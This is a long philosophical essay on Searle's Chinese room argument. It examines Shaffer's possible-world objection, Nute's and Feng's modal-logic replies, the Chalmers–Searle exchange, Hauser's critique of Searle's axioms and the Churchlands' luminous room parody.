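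Searle gave a different argument against getting meaning from syntax, which was that nothing in the shuffling of symbols determines whether they are about chess or the stock market. In w1 the law of nature would determine this, but it would have to be very detailed to distinguish the two subjects by structure alone.

Searle may object that syntax is then not sufficient *by itself*, since it needs the law. Shaffer quotes him as writing in 1992 that syntax is not the same as semantics, "nor is it sufficient for" it. In a nearly identical passage in the paper about the wall, Searle wrote "nor is it by itself sufficient for", and Axiom 3 also contains "by itself". But brains also depend on the laws of nature to produce thoughts, and Searle still calls certain brain processes sufficient for intentionality, which means being about something. In the abstract of his 1980 article, he describes this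 as an empirical fact about causes. If Searle can take the laws of nature for granted for brains, Shaffer can do so for syntax in w1.

The objection has some force against the other half of strong AI, which Searle describes as the claim that running the right program is all there is to thinking. In w1, syntax causes meaning, and a cause is not all there is to its effect. Shaffer more or less accepts this. He says that strong AI may turn out less "deflationary" than it looks, meaning less committed to the idea that meaning is nothing more than handling symbols.

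### How rich is rich enough?

In w1, the man's syntax is supposed to be too poor for meaning to emerge, but by line 6 he already responds to Chinese as well as a fluent speaker. Shaffer goes further when he explains the argument, saying that the man matches a Chinese speaker "both internally and externally" in formal respects, so that even the steps from one state to the next correspond. If the room already has all the syntax that a Chinese speaker has, it is hard to see what a richer program would add.

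Shaffer could withdraw the remark about the inside, since it is not one of his nine lines. Line 6 is only about behaviour, and two programs that behave alike can work very differently. "Richer" would then refer to how the program is organised. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports several suggestions about what Searle's room leaves out. Georges Rey pointed out in 1986 that a system shut in a room is not functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker, who perceives the world and acts in it. In 2002 he sketched "a modest mind", a system that perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals, and translates sentences into and out of its own internal representations. The Churchlands thought the room used the wrong computational strategies.

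This answer also fits a distinction that the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt drew in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they thought Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that any program that passes the Turing test must understand. They did not think he had refuted "empirical strong AI", the thesis that someone could program a computer to satisfy the ordinary criteria of understanding. Shaffer could likewise say that in w1 a program can pass the Turing test without understanding anything, while a better-organised program does understand.

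But Searle can then write a new rule book, since he never meant his argument to depend on the details of the program. If the richer program needs a camera, he gives the man a ticker tape of the digits it produces, and the man has more work to do but still doesn't know what any of it is about. Searle can put a man in a room with any program Shaffer describes, as long as it consists of formal rules. So Shaffer has to say what happens in w1 when a man runs a program that *is* rich enough.

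Shaffer himself answers that the man would understand Chinese. Suppose that on Monday the man's rule book falls just short of what the law in w1 requires, and on Tuesday the programmers send in the few pages it lacks. The man would go from having no idea that anyone is asking about hamburgers to knowing it, although the new pages, like the old ones, mention only shapes. A law of nature could perhaps work like this, but line 1 would then be false of the man on Tuesday, so his room would not be the one in Searle's story. A critic who says that nobody could run a rich enough program without understanding Chinese is giving the first version of the systems reply, which Shaffer dismissed as question-begging. Shaffer can still say that he claims this only about w1.

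Shaffer could instead keep the complete match between the man and a Chinese speaker, and say that the law in w1 requires syntax richer than any human's. Chinese speakers in w1 would then understand Chinese for some other reason, perhaps the biological one Searle favours. This is consistent too, but it would make strong AI false in the world Shaffer invented to protect it. He defines strong AI as the view that mental content is, or is at least determined by, the handling of formal symbols according to rules. In this version of w1, the room and the speaker have the same syntax but only the speaker has the mental content, so syntax does not determine it.

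Shaffer's best remaining option is to say that the room's syntax is already rich enough and that something other than the man understands Chinese. His footnotes allow for this. In them he says that the same points apply to the room's understanding, and that if his solution turns out to agree with the second version of the systems reply, he is content to regard it as a clearer statement of that reply. He still does not beg the question, because he is describing a possible world, not making a claim about actual computers.

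On this reading, though, richer programs no longer play a part in the example. SM fails in w1 because the man can lack understanding while something else in the room has it. Copeland made the same objection to the step from the man to the system. But because Shaffer writes that step into the argument as a premise, he has a harder task than Copeland. To show that SM is false, he needs w1 to be really possible, and his evidence is that he sees no contradiction in it. That is enough to support his more cautious charge that Searle has not proved SM.

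## Nute's reply and what "not sufficient" means

Premise 7 is that if the story of the room is possible, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer's case against the premise depends on reading it as a very strong claim about what could never happen. The philosopher Donald Nute answered him two years later in a three-page reply in the same journal, *Minds and Machines*. Nute argues that Shaffer has misread the premise and that the argument does not contain the logical error Shaffer alleges.

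Feng, a philosopher at Wuhan University, reports this reply in a Chinese article about the dispute. According to Feng, Nute takes "not sufficient" to mean that semantics does not always arise from syntax, and thinks Shaffer takes it to mean that semantics never does.

### "Not always" and "never"

Being a mammal is not sufficient for living on land, because whales are mammals and live in the sea. One whale is enough to make this statement true, however many horses live on land. The statement therefore does not imply that no mammal lives on land.

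Feng points out that "sufficient" is also stronger than an ordinary "if", because it means that the first thing *necessarily* brings the second. Saying that the first is not sufficient for the second means that the first occurs without the second in at least one possible world.

Logicians write □ for "necessarily", ◇ for "possibly", → for "if … then", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". If SY stands for "there is syntax" and SE for "there is semantics", the claims in this dispute are:

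- □(SY → SE): syntax is sufficient for semantics. Every possible world with syntax has semantics too.
- ◇(SY ∧ ¬SE): syntax is not sufficient for semantics, on Nute's reading. At least one possible world has syntax without semantics.
- □(SY → ¬SE): syntax never comes with semantics. No possible world has both.

Nute's formula is the negation of the claim that syntax is sufficient for meaning, while the formula with "never" is much stronger. Shaffer's imaginary world w1, where meaning emerges from rich enough syntax, is a counterexample to "never" but not to "not always", because syntax can produce meaning in some cases without doing so in all of them.

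Nute's reading fits what Searle wrote. In 1990, Searle defined strong AI as the claim that suitably programmed computers *must* have thoughts, so denying it means only that they need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a 2010 passage in which he says that all the systems running a given program form a class, defined without regard to what they are made of. Because the definition leaves out the biological powers by which brains cause thought, the class could include some systems that have those powers and others that do not. Searle also grants that brains run programs. If he meant that syntax never comes with semantics, he would have to deny that a brain could run a program and think. Anyone who reads and understands an English sentence would then be a counterexample, and Shaffer would not have needed to invent w1.

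But there is some basis for Shaffer's reading. Shaffer paraphrases premise 7 as saying that semantics "cannot arise out of syntax alone", and Searle does believe this. It is easy to confuse with premise 7 because premise 7 leads to it. Striking a match is not sufficient for lighting it, since wet matches do not light. So when a struck match does light, something besides the striking, such as dryness, has helped. Similarly, if one system runs a program without understanding anything, then any system that runs it and does understand must owe this partly to something else. Searle can therefore conclude "never by itself" from "not always", without needing "never" as a premise.

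### Whether the misreading matters

Feng agrees with Nute that Shaffer reads too much into premise 7, but thinks this leaves open whether the premise is true. Suppose someone misreads "most of the shops are open" as "all of the shops are open", finds one that is shut, and declares the statement false. Pointing out the misreading answers the objection, but it doesn't show that most of the shops are open. Feng complains that Nute concludes too quickly that the argument has no hole, because Nute gives no reason to think premise 7 is true.

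This is a little hard on Nute if he meant only to answer Shaffer's charge, since he could do that without proving every premise. But it is a fair warning to anyone who takes his reply as proof that the argument is sound. Feng, who thinks the Chinese room argument fails, concludes that neither Shaffer nor Nute has shown whether it has this particular gap.

Feng therefore asks whether w1 could refute the correctly read premise. To do that, w1 would have to support □(SY → SE), the claim that syntax brings semantics in every possible world. Feng supposes that Shaffer means this when he says that syntax is sufficient in w1.

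Feng's description of w1 differs from Shaffer's in saying that the man in the room understands Chinese. Shaffer says that he knows none, as line 1 of the reconstruction requires. The slip does not damage Feng's main argument, which is about the link between syntax and semantics, regardless of who understands Chinese.

### From "possibly necessary" to "necessary"

Feng sets out the argument that Shaffer would need:

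1. Possibly, it is necessary that syntax brings semantics. In symbols, ◇□(SY → SE).
2. Whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. In symbols, ◇□p → □p.
3. So it is necessary that syntax brings semantics. In symbols, □(SY → SE).

Line 2 is a principle of S5, the system of modal logic that philosophers usually use for possibility in the broadest sense. In S5, every possible world is possible from the standpoint of every other. Suppose someone in w1 says truly that p holds in every possible world. He means the same worlds we would mean, including ours, so p holds in our world and in all the others.

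The conclusion contradicts Searle, and it requires granting only that something is possible. Feng shows why nobody should grant this lightly, using Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. When Feng wrote, mathematicians had neither proved nor refuted the conjecture. But mathematical truths are the same in every possible world, so it is either true in all of them or false in all of them.

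Suppose a student says that the conjecture is possibly true. If she means that nobody has shown it to be false, she is right, but nothing follows about whether it is true. If she means that it is true in some possible world, her claim is as strong as saying that it is true. Her friend could just as easily say that the conjecture is possibly false, and by the same reasoning he would have refuted it. One of them must be describing something impossible, even though neither can find a contradiction in what the other says.

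Feng thinks that Shaffer is in the same position as these students. Shaffer asks his readers to consider w1 and assume that meaning emerges there, but people can consider and assume things that later turn out to be impossible. Shaffer also says that such emergence involves no contradiction. Feng replies that Shaffer has shown at most that nobody has found a contradiction, which is different from showing that there is none.

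Feng adds that Shaffer seems to equate what is possible with what is free of contradiction. On that assumption, Shaffer can show that □(SY → SE) is possible only by showing that it is true. If he had evidence that it was true, he could use that evidence directly against premise 7 and would not need w1.

This undermines the most attractive part of Shaffer's paper, its advice to claim only that syntax *could* be sufficient for semantics. If "sufficient" means that the connection holds in every possible world, then in the modal logic S5 this claim is equivalent to the claim that syntax *is* sufficient.

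Feng finds the same pattern in other debates. Some theists argue that there could be a perfect being that exists necessarily, and conclude that there is one. An atheist can begin with the possibility that there is no perfect being and reach the opposite conclusion. Some philosophers argue that the physical facts could necessitate all the facts about conscious experience, and therefore do. Feng concludes that such arguments have no practical use in a debate, because anyone who could justify the premise would already have good reason to accept the conclusion.

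Searle also relies on a claim about possibility, as a defender of strong AI may object. In S5 that claim is necessarily true if it is true at all, which fits his description of it as a logical truth. But Searle has to describe only one situation, in which a man uses a rule book and some paper. On Feng's interpretation, Shaffer has to describe a world in which something is true of *every* possible situation. It is easy to tell a story about a green swan, but hard to see what story could show that swans must be green. So Searle has the easier task, as long as his story really does describe syntax without understanding.

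### A law of nature in one world

Feng assumes that the link between syntax and semantics in w1 holds in every possible world. Shaffer says only that the laws of nature *of w1* permit meaning to emerge from rich syntax. Other worlds can have other laws, so a link that holds by law in w1 need not hold in every world.

If the link is only a law of w1, the S5 argument does not apply. The principle that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary works when "possibly" and "necessarily" cover the same worlds. Here "possibly" covers worlds with different laws from ours, while "necessarily" covers only worlds that share the laws of w1. Similarly, some countries require everyone to vote, but it does not follow that everyone in Britain must.

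Shaffer can therefore say that w1 is possible without claiming that strong AI is true in every world. But then w1 does not contradict Searle's claim as Nute reads it. That claim requires only one possible world with syntax and no semantics, such as a world with rich syntax but without w1's special law. Even a philosopher living in w1 could truthfully say that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, if he meant that some possible worlds have syntax without semantics.

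Shaffer's own description suggests that there are such worlds. He arrives at w1 by adding an emergent property to a world like ours, which makes sense only if a world with the same syntax could lack that property. He remarks in a footnote that w1 may be the actual world, but that would mean only that our world has the property, not that every world must.

So w1 contradicts Searle's claim only if its link holds in all possible worlds, but in that case Shaffer has not justified his assumption that w1 is possible. If the link is only a law of w1, the assumption is easier to accept but does not contradict Searle. Either way, Shaffer has not refuted premise 7 if "sufficient" means sufficient in every possible world, though Searle's opponents may mean something weaker.

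### How strong a link strong AI claims

Being a widow is *logically* sufficient for having been married, since it would be a contradiction to call someone a widow who never married. Being water is *metaphysically* sufficient for containing hydrogen, if philosophers who follow Saul Kripke are right that no possible world contains water without hydrogen. Chemists had to discover that water contains hydrogen, because this isn't part of the meaning of the word "water". Feng notes that philosophers widely conflated logical and metaphysical necessity until Kripke produced such examples, and that Shaffer still seems to do so. Letting go of a stone is only *lawfully* sufficient for its falling, since it would float in some worlds with other laws.

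In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers defends strong AI, which he takes to be the view that carrying out certain computations is sufficient for having a mind, and in particular for having conscious experiences. He adds that this connection holds "only with natural necessity", his term for necessity under the laws of nature. He says it is logically possible for any computation to take place without consciousness.

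Chalmers prefers to discuss consciousness rather than mind because he thinks Searle's argument is really about consciousness. On Nute's reading, Searle claims that there is a possible world where the program runs and the mind is missing. Chalmers accepts this claim about consciousness but sees no problem in it for strong AI. He thinks there is also a possible world with brains exactly like ours and no consciousness, and nobody infers from this that brains do not produce consciousness in our world.

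To refute strong AI as Chalmers defends it, Searle therefore needs a room that obeys our laws of nature and contains no understanding. A room in a possible world with different laws would not be enough, just as a story about a floating stone would not refute a physicist who says that stones fall.

Searle himself insists on this kind of distinction. In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of Chalmers's book, Searle (1997) objected to an argument that relied on a world with different laws. Chalmers had argued that a world could be physically just like ours and contain no consciousness, so consciousness must be something beyond the physical. Searle answered that if he may imagine different laws, he can also imagine flying pigs and living rocks, but that this doesn't show that flying and life are not physical. He also wrote that a conscious thermostat is not a contradiction, but is "quite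 out of the question" for anyone who takes biology seriously.

In Chalmers and Searle (1997), *'Consciousness and the Philosophers'*, Chalmers replied that the pigs were a poor comparison. A world with flying pigs would not be physically like ours, because its matter would be in different places. But Searle had admitted that a world without consciousness could be physically like ours. Searle answered that if consciousness is a physical feature of brains, removing it is also a physical change.

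Searle and Chalmers disagreed about whether consciousness is physical. But Searle said that anyone who knew the facts of nature, *including the laws*, could derive that a particular brain must be conscious, and Chalmers agreed, provided that the laws include "bridging" laws that connect physical processes with experience. So when Searle calls brain processes sufficient for consciousness, he means sufficient given the laws of nature. If he then rejects programs because they are not sufficient in every possible world, he is applying a test that brains would fail too.

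Chalmers also thinks that one of the bridging laws of our world links consciousness to the way a system is organised. In a further reply to Searle, he says that a system with the right organisation and no consciousness is logically possible but "empirically impossible", because a law connects the two. His view is close to the suggestion in Shaffer's footnote that our world may be w1. On this version of the objection, Shaffer could say that Searle has not ruled out a law in our world by which rich enough syntax brings semantics, and he would not need a world that refutes premise 7.

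Searle can reply that his original target was stronger than a law of nature: the view that thinking is nothing more than running the right program. If that were true, there would be no possible world in which the program ran but thinking was absent. Searle reasons this way in his review, where he imagines silicon chips that replace his brain and produce the same behaviour without any consciousness. He concludes that consciousness cannot be "just a matter of behavior or functional organization".

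Nute's reading is enough for Searle to refute the "nothing more" version of strong AI, because one possible exception refutes that version, even if the exception breaks our laws of nature. But Searle also wanted to show that no program is sufficient for thinking, and he rejected Chalmers's version too. In the review, he says that cars and thermostats can have any amount of functional organisation and still feel no pain. That is a claim about the actual world, and a Chinese room that is merely possible does not support it.

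### Would a room in our world understand?

Such a room may not be possible in our world, because the man might die before he finished his first answer. Other people could take over, but then no single person would carry out the whole program, and Searle could no longer ask one man what he had understood.

Suppose that one man could run a program that copied a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. Chalmers argues that a room in our world where the man did this would be conscious. Chalmers begins with a Chinese speaker looking at a red apple. A tiny demon replaces one of the speaker's neurons, receiving and sending the same signals as the neuron did. More demons replace more neurons until no neurons are left.

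The demons then begin to double up. One demon takes over the work of two neighbours and keeps track of both neurons' states on slips of paper. This continues until a single demon is running among billions of slips, reading some and updating others. He is now in the position of the man in the Chinese room. Through him, the slips affect one another in the same pattern as the original neurons did.

If the final system has no experiences, they must have disappeared at some point during the replacement. They might have faded gradually, so that at some stage there was a person who saw only a faint red but still sincerely described the apple as bright. Or they might have vanished all at once, when a single neuron or demon was replaced. Chalmers finds both implausible. He thinks it much more likely that the experiences stay the same throughout, and that at the end they belong to the network of slips,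 not to the demon.

Searle replies that this begs the question. He says that if brains cause consciousness through their biology, someone could build a robot that was organised to behave as if it were conscious but was not, and Chalmers's argument doesn't show that this is impossible. In the later exchange, he adds that Chalmers just assumes that a person's reports must keep up with changes in his experience. Chalmers replies that he argues in his book against the alternative, in which a person could notice his experience changing while his mouth kept saying that nothing had changed. He says this would require a bizarre law connecting physical states with beliefs.

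Chalmers does not prove that the room is conscious, because he relies on judgments of plausibility that Searle does not share. But Searle presents the room as an exception to strong AI, so he has to give a reason for thinking that it contains no understanding. He also cannot dismiss the example for involving one special program, because his argument is supposed to cover every program. As Chalmers says, if even one program could produce a mind in such a room, the room is not a general objection to strong AI.

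The man's report does not help to decide between them, because Chalmers agrees that the demon would understand no Chinese. They disagree about whether anything else in the room would understand it.

### Syntax without the man's understanding

The same question arises even if Searle needs only a logically possible room. On Nute's reading, Searle must describe a possible world with syntax but no semantics, ◇(SY ∧ ¬SE). Lines 1 to 6 of Shaffer's reconstruction describe a man who handles syntax but knows no Chinese. This is a case of syntax without semantics only if nothing else in the room understands Chinese either.

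In a footnote, Feng overlooks the difference and treats the question of whether the man understands Chinese as the question of whether there is any semantics in Searle's imagined world. If they were the same question, Nute would need no further reason for premise 7. The story would be a case of syntax without semantics, and premise 8 is that the story is possible. Premise 7 would then be true because of what "not sufficient" means, and Feng could not say that Nute had left its truth open.

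Supporters of the systems reply and the virtual mind reply think that whether the man understands Chinese is a different question from whether anything does. If something other than the man could understand Chinese, his ignorance does not make SE false, and premise 7 needs a defence after all.

Nute's reading does make that defence easier. Copeland objected that the system might understand Chinese even if the man does not, but a claim about possibility does not require the man's lack of understanding to entail the system's. There could be a company that, like its cleaner, has never sold any pyjamas. Likewise, Searle needs only one possible room where neither the man nor the system understands Chinese and the program has produced no other mind.

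Copeland could accept such a room, since he never said that the system must understand. Chalmers accepts that there could be one without consciousness. But Searle has to persuade someone who believes that running the right program is sufficient for understanding in every possible world. She will say that something understands Chinese in every room where that program runs, even if the man does not.

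Searle could tell a believer in strong AI that she can imagine a room where nothing understands, and many people would say that they can. But then the man plays no role in the argument, because Searle could just as well have asked her to imagine a laptop that runs the program and understands nothing. Anyone who believed in strong AI would have denied that such a laptop is possible, and the man was supposed to give her a reason to change her mind.

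Searle could appeal to his general principle that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. But that principle is line 9 of Shaffer's reconstruction, the conclusion that premise 7 was supposed to help establish.

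## The derivation from axioms and the charge that its terms shift

Searle's general principle, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, is also a premise of the derivation he published in 1990. Axiom 1 is that programs are formal (syntactic), Axiom 2 is that minds have mental contents (semantics), and Axiom 3 is that syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics. Searle concludes that programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds. The derivation does not mention the man in the room, so if it works, Searle can refute strong AI without inferring anything from what the man understands.

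Axiom 2 is the least disputed. Searle had met people who rejected it because they thought mental contents were an illusion and brains, like computers, contained only syntax. Anyone who holds this view can reject the derivation, but can no longer claim that a computer understands Chinese in the sense that Searle thinks people do. Most critics attack one of the other two axioms or argue that a word changes meaning between them.

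### Does the conclusion follow?

Hauser translated the derivation into logical notation in two ways. On the simpler reading, each line is about all or some of the things of a certain kind. ("Program" here covers only the right programs, the ones that a believer in strong AI considers sufficient for a mind.)

1. Every program is formal.
2. Every mind has semantics.
3. Not everything formal has semantics.
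4. So not every program is a mind.

This argument is invalid, because another argument of the same form has true premises and a false conclusion. Its premises are that every square is a rectangle, that every shape with all its sides equal has two neighbouring sides equal, and that not every rectangle has two neighbouring sides equal. Its conclusion is that not every square has all its sides equal. The rectangles that make the third premise true are not squares. Hauser makes the same point about Searle's third line. The line is true because the uninterpreted strings of symbols that students meet in logic classes are formal and have no semantics. But those strings are not programs, and the premises do not rule out that every program of the right kind has semantics.

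Strengthening the third line to "nothing formal has semantics" would make the argument valid. Hauser rejects the stronger line because the sentences on a printed page have both syntax and meaning. Searle could answer that a printed sentence has only the meaning that readers give it, whereas a thought has meaning of its own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls the first kind of meaning derived and the second intrinsic. But the stronger line would still be false by his own account, since he grants that brains run programs and have thoughts.

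Hauser's other reading uses the words "sufficient" and "by itself", which the simple version ignores. It is about properties and about what must be so. In the notation, ∀ means "for every", and F marks a property as formal:

1. F(P). Being a program is a formal property.
2. □∀x(Mx → Sx). Necessarily, whatever has a mind has semantics.
3. ∀Q(F(Q) → ¬□∀x(Qx → Sx)). No formal property necessarily brings semantics with it.
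4. So ¬□∀x(Px → Mx). Being a program does not necessarily bring a mind with it.

This version is valid. Being a program is a formal property, so by line 3 there is a possible world containing a program without semantics. By line 2, anything with a mind has semantics, so this program has no mind, which is all that line 4 requires.

The two versions differ in line 3. In the simple version, that line is about some formal things, which might not include any programs. In this version, it is about every formal property, so it applies to programs if being a program is a formal property.

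### Programs that run and programs that do not

Hauser accepts that this version is valid, but he thinks line 1 is false. Believers in strong AI say that *running* the program is sufficient for having a mind, not that storing it on a disk is, so the conclusion counts against their view only if "program" means a running program. Line 1 must then mean that being a running program is a formal property.

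Hauser argues that a running program is not purely syntactic. A copy stored on a disk and a running copy have the same syntax, which makes them copies of one program, so whatever distinguishes them is not syntactic. The running copy goes through its steps in time, each causing the next, while the stored copy does nothing.

Axiom 1 can therefore mean either that syntax, a list of symbols and rules, is enough to specify a program, or that a machine running a program has only syntactic properties. The first claim is close to a definition, but it implies nothing about running machines. Similarly, a marathon is defined by its distance, but people who run one also get tired.

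Searle usually words the axiom as a claim about how programs are defined. In his 1984 book, the premise was that a program is entirely defined by its formal structure. In his March 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, he started from the premises that programs are "defined purely formally or syntactically" and that minds have content. From this, he said, "it follows immediately that the program by itself cannot constitute the mind". The conclusion follows immediately only if a program has no properties beyond those in its definition.

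*Can a Machine Think?* (1997), an essay on the 1984 book, describes the same mistake as confusing having formal properties with being a purely formal object. An English text also has formal properties, since it consists of individually meaningless letters and much of its grammar can be checked by rule, but it would be silly to conclude that the text is meaningless. The essay also objects to Searle's remark that digital computers have "by definition, a syntax alone". That definition makes the conclusion follow, but it leaves open whether an actual machine, when running, is a computer in that sense.

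The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chalmers made the point with a parody in 1996. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is absurd, and here the mistake is easy to see. Only the recipe on the page is syntactic, but the conclusion is about carrying it out, which also involves flour, butter and a hot oven.

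A defender of Searle can use the same example in reply. The flour and the heat make the cake crumbly, and a baker who followed the same steps with sawdust would not get a cake. A recipe can rule out sawdust by specifying flour, but a program cannot specify a material, because according to strong AI the material does not matter. So even though carrying out a recipe adds something relevant to the written steps, carrying out a program may add nothing relevant beyond its syntax.

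This difference between programs and recipes is real, so the parody gives no reason to think that programs produce minds. But to point it out, the defender has had to add the premise that carrying out a program adds nothing that could matter to meaning. That premise is much closer to the second reading of Axiom 1 than to the first, and it doesn't follow from any definition of "program".

### What running a program adds

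The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Cole, Dennett, Margaret Boden and Chalmers among the critics who objected that a computer running a program is not "syntax alone". Dennett noted that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add two numbers. A running computer is a physical system in which some voltage changes, which people find it useful to describe as 0s and 1s, cause others. The encyclopedia adds that a character in a program is sometimes just a switch that turns a dot on a screen red or makes a car change gear.

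Searle knows that computers have physical properties. He says his own give off heat and make humming and sometimes crunching noises. He even allows that no "logically compelling reason" prevents them from giving off consciousness as well, although he considers this scientifically out of the question. But he thinks this possibility doesn't help strong AI, because any such consciousness would come from the hardware. The second reading of Axiom 1 therefore has to be narrower than it first looked. It must mean that the only properties a machine has *because of the program it runs* are syntactic.

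Even the narrower claim is doubtful. The hum comes from the fan, and would be much the same if the computer were running a different program. The car changes gear at the right moment because of its program, and would still do so on a different kind of chip running the same program. So some effects of running a program come neither from abstract symbols alone nor from one particular material. Critics think understanding could be such an effect. Searle disagrees, but Axiom 1 is compatible with either view.

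According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, John Haugeland made the bolder argument in 2002 that people can make sense of a computer as executing a program only if they see its processor as responding to the instructions as meaningful. If so, a running program would have some semantics. But a lock also responds correctly to its key, and few people would say that the key means anything to the lock. Even if Haugeland is right, an instruction such as "add" could mean something to a processor without a word such as "hamburger" meaning anything to it.

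Georges Rey's objection, also from 2002, is more modest and harder to answer. He says that the symbols programs handle can and usually do have meanings, and "it's just that the semantics is not involved in the specification". Searle supports Axiom 1 by pointing out that an instruction to print a 0 does not specify what the 0 stands for. Rey can accept this and still hold that the 0 stands for something.

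### Moving the weight to Axiom 3

Searle could avoid all these objections by using "program" to mean a running program and reading Axiom 3 as the claim that carrying out syntactic operations is never sufficient for semantics. The derivation would then need only the premise that to run a program is to carry out syntactic operations, which Hauser could accept. It would no longer need running to be a formal property.

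Searle introduces Axiom 3 in two sentences. In the first, he says that having the symbols by themselves, "just having the syntax", is not sufficient for having the semantics. In the second, he says that "merely manipulating symbols is not enough to guarantee knowledge of what they mean". He treats these as the same point, but the second sentence replaces "having" with "manipulating" and "semantics" with "knowledge".

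Almost everyone can accept the claim about having symbols. A logician who invents a formal language lays down symbols and rules, and has to supply the meanings separately. Hauser says he does not dispute Axiom 3, which he takes as a claim about formal properties. But the claim about manipulating symbols is what a believer in strong AI denies. She holds that the right operations on symbols produce a mind, not that a list of symbols has one.

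The change from "semantics" to "knowledge" also matters because, on several theories of meaning, a state inside a system can be about something without the system being aware of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dennett accused Searle of confusing semantics with the *consciousness* of semantics. On these theories, a state might represent kiwis because nearby kiwis reliably cause it, or because it is linked to other states that represent birds and flightlessness. Searle rejects such theories, but anyone who accepts one can agree that manipulating symbols does not guarantee knowledge of what they mean and still hold that the symbols mean something.

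The derivation has a problem on either reading of Axiom 3. If the axiom is about merely having symbols, it is easy to grant, but the conclusion about running programs follows only with a disputed version of Axiom 1. If the axiom is about every way of manipulating symbols, the conclusion follows, but a defender of strong AI has no reason to grant the axiom until Searle argues for it.

### "Strong AI" and "causal powers"

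The two phrases Hauser himself says shift in meaning are "strong AI" and "causal powers (at least) equivalent to those of brains". He thinks they mislead people about how much Searle has proved, a separate complaint from his objections to the derivation itself.

Hauser separates three claims that people confuse under the name "strong AI". He calls them Actual AI (some computers already think), Possible AI (computers can or someday will think) and Essential AI (thinking is nothing other than running the right program). The derivation's conclusion contradicts only Essential AI. But Searle contrasts strong AI with weak AI, the view that computers are useful for simulating minds, which tempts people to infer that if strong AI is false, computers *only* simulate minds. That would contradict Actual AI, but the derivation establishes nothing about whether some computers already think.

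The same shift in meaning can go unnoticed in the word "just". When Searle denies that a computer could think just by running a program, he means that running it is not sufficient in every possible case. Hauser notes that in ordinary speech you can kill someone just by beheading them, although it is not logically necessary that a beheaded person dies. Running a program might be enough for thinking in this everyday sense even if Searle's conclusion is true.

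The phrase about causal powers comes from the next stage of Searle's article, where he adds the axiom that brains cause minds and concludes that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains. Hauser objects to using this conclusion to argue that existing computers lack such powers and so do not think. If "equivalent" means equivalent in every respect, he replies, Searle's conclusion does not follow from his axiom. The same reasoning would show that dynamite cannot kill anyone, because atomic bombs cause death and dynamite lacks the powers of an atomic bomb. If "equivalent" means only "equally able to cause minds", the conclusion follows trivially, but then we must settle whether computers think before we can say that they lack these powers.

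Searle had compared brains with engines. He argued that if a petrol engine drives his car at 75 miles an hour, a diesel engine that does the same must have at least an equivalent power output. *Can a Machine Think?* finds a gap here too. Finding a 200-horsepower engine in a car that has been doing 75 shows that 200 horsepower is enough for that speed, but an otherwise identical car might manage it with less.

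These criticisms are right about the inferences they describe, but Searle denies making some of them. He wrote in 1990 that he had not tried to prove that a computer cannot think. When another critic accused him of treating what is sufficient for a mind as necessary for one, he replied that he meant "equivalent" in the weak sense. Hauser's complaint is fairer against Searle's 1980 claim that a programmed computer understands exactly nothing. That claim is about actual machines, and neither the derivation nor the weak sense of "equivalent" supports it.

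### The luminous room

On the reading that makes the derivation valid, the conclusion depends almost entirely on Axiom 3. Churchland and Churchland say that the axiom carries "90 percent of the weight" of the conclusion, which is almost identical to it, and that assuming it begs the question against the research programme of classical AI. They allow that the axiom may be true but deny that Searle is entitled to claim he knows it.

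To show that the apparent obviousness of Searle's third axiom is weak evidence for it, the Churchlands constructed a parallel argument that someone might have made against Maxwell's theory of light in the 1860s. The first axiom of the parallel argument is that electricity and magnetism are forces, and the second is that light is essentially luminous. The third is that forces alone neither constitute luminance nor are enough to produce it. The conclusion is that electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor are enough to produce it.

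In the supporting story, someone waves a magnet in a dark room and produces no visible light. Maxwell can protest that the magnet moves about a million billion times too slowly. His opponent will reply that speed is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything essential to light under Maxwell's theory. Maxwell can then insist that the room is luminous, but too faintly for human eyes to see. He would be right, but the Churchlands imagine that people in the 1860s would have ridiculed the claim.

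Maxwell can usefully say no more than that the third axiom is false and begs the question, that the dark room shows nothing about the nature of light, and that only research will settle the matter. The Churchlands think classical AI should answer Searle in the same way. They add that clever people have often thought something impossible because they could not imagine it. Bishop Berkeley found it unintelligible that waves in the air could constitute sound, and Blake and Goethe found it inconceivable that small particles could constitute light.

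The Churchlands' luminous room argument, which they call "transparently fallacious", is valid but has a false third axiom. If forces really were never sufficient for luminance, Maxwell's theory would be wrong. That axiom would once have seemed obvious, so the parallel is a reason to ask what supports Searle's third axiom besides its seeming obvious. It is not evidence of an invalid step in his derivation, and it does not show that his axiom is false.

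An argument may reasonably have a premise that is stronger than its conclusion. A zoologist who has examined enough birds can reasonably argue that no parrot has teeth because no bird does. Her evidence about birds does not depend on a prior view about parrots. Searle similarly avoids begging the question if he has evidence for Axiom 3 that someone undecided about strong AI could accept.

### Is the axiom a logical truth?

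Searle answers that no evidence is needed, because the axiom is a logical truth and anyone who tries to imagine the opposite will run into inconsistencies. To demonstrate this, he supposes that undetectable Chinese thinking really is going on in the room, and asks what makes it specifically *Chinese*. The man interprets the symbols as chess moves, and a bystander interprets them as stock-market predictions. "Which semantics is the system giving off now?" Searle asks. He intends these examples to show that nothing makes the thinking specifically Chinese.

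This is a good question, but it does not expose an inconsistency. Believers in strong AI do not think the symbols get their meaning from the man's daydreams or the bystander's. If a nurse watching a patient's brain activity on a screen reads it as a game of chess, the patient is still thinking about his breakfast. The fact that an onlooker can interpret a process differently does not show that the process has no meaning of its own.

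Searle would agree about the patient, because he thinks brains have intrinsic content and symbols do not. But the dispute is about whether running a program can produce intrinsic content.

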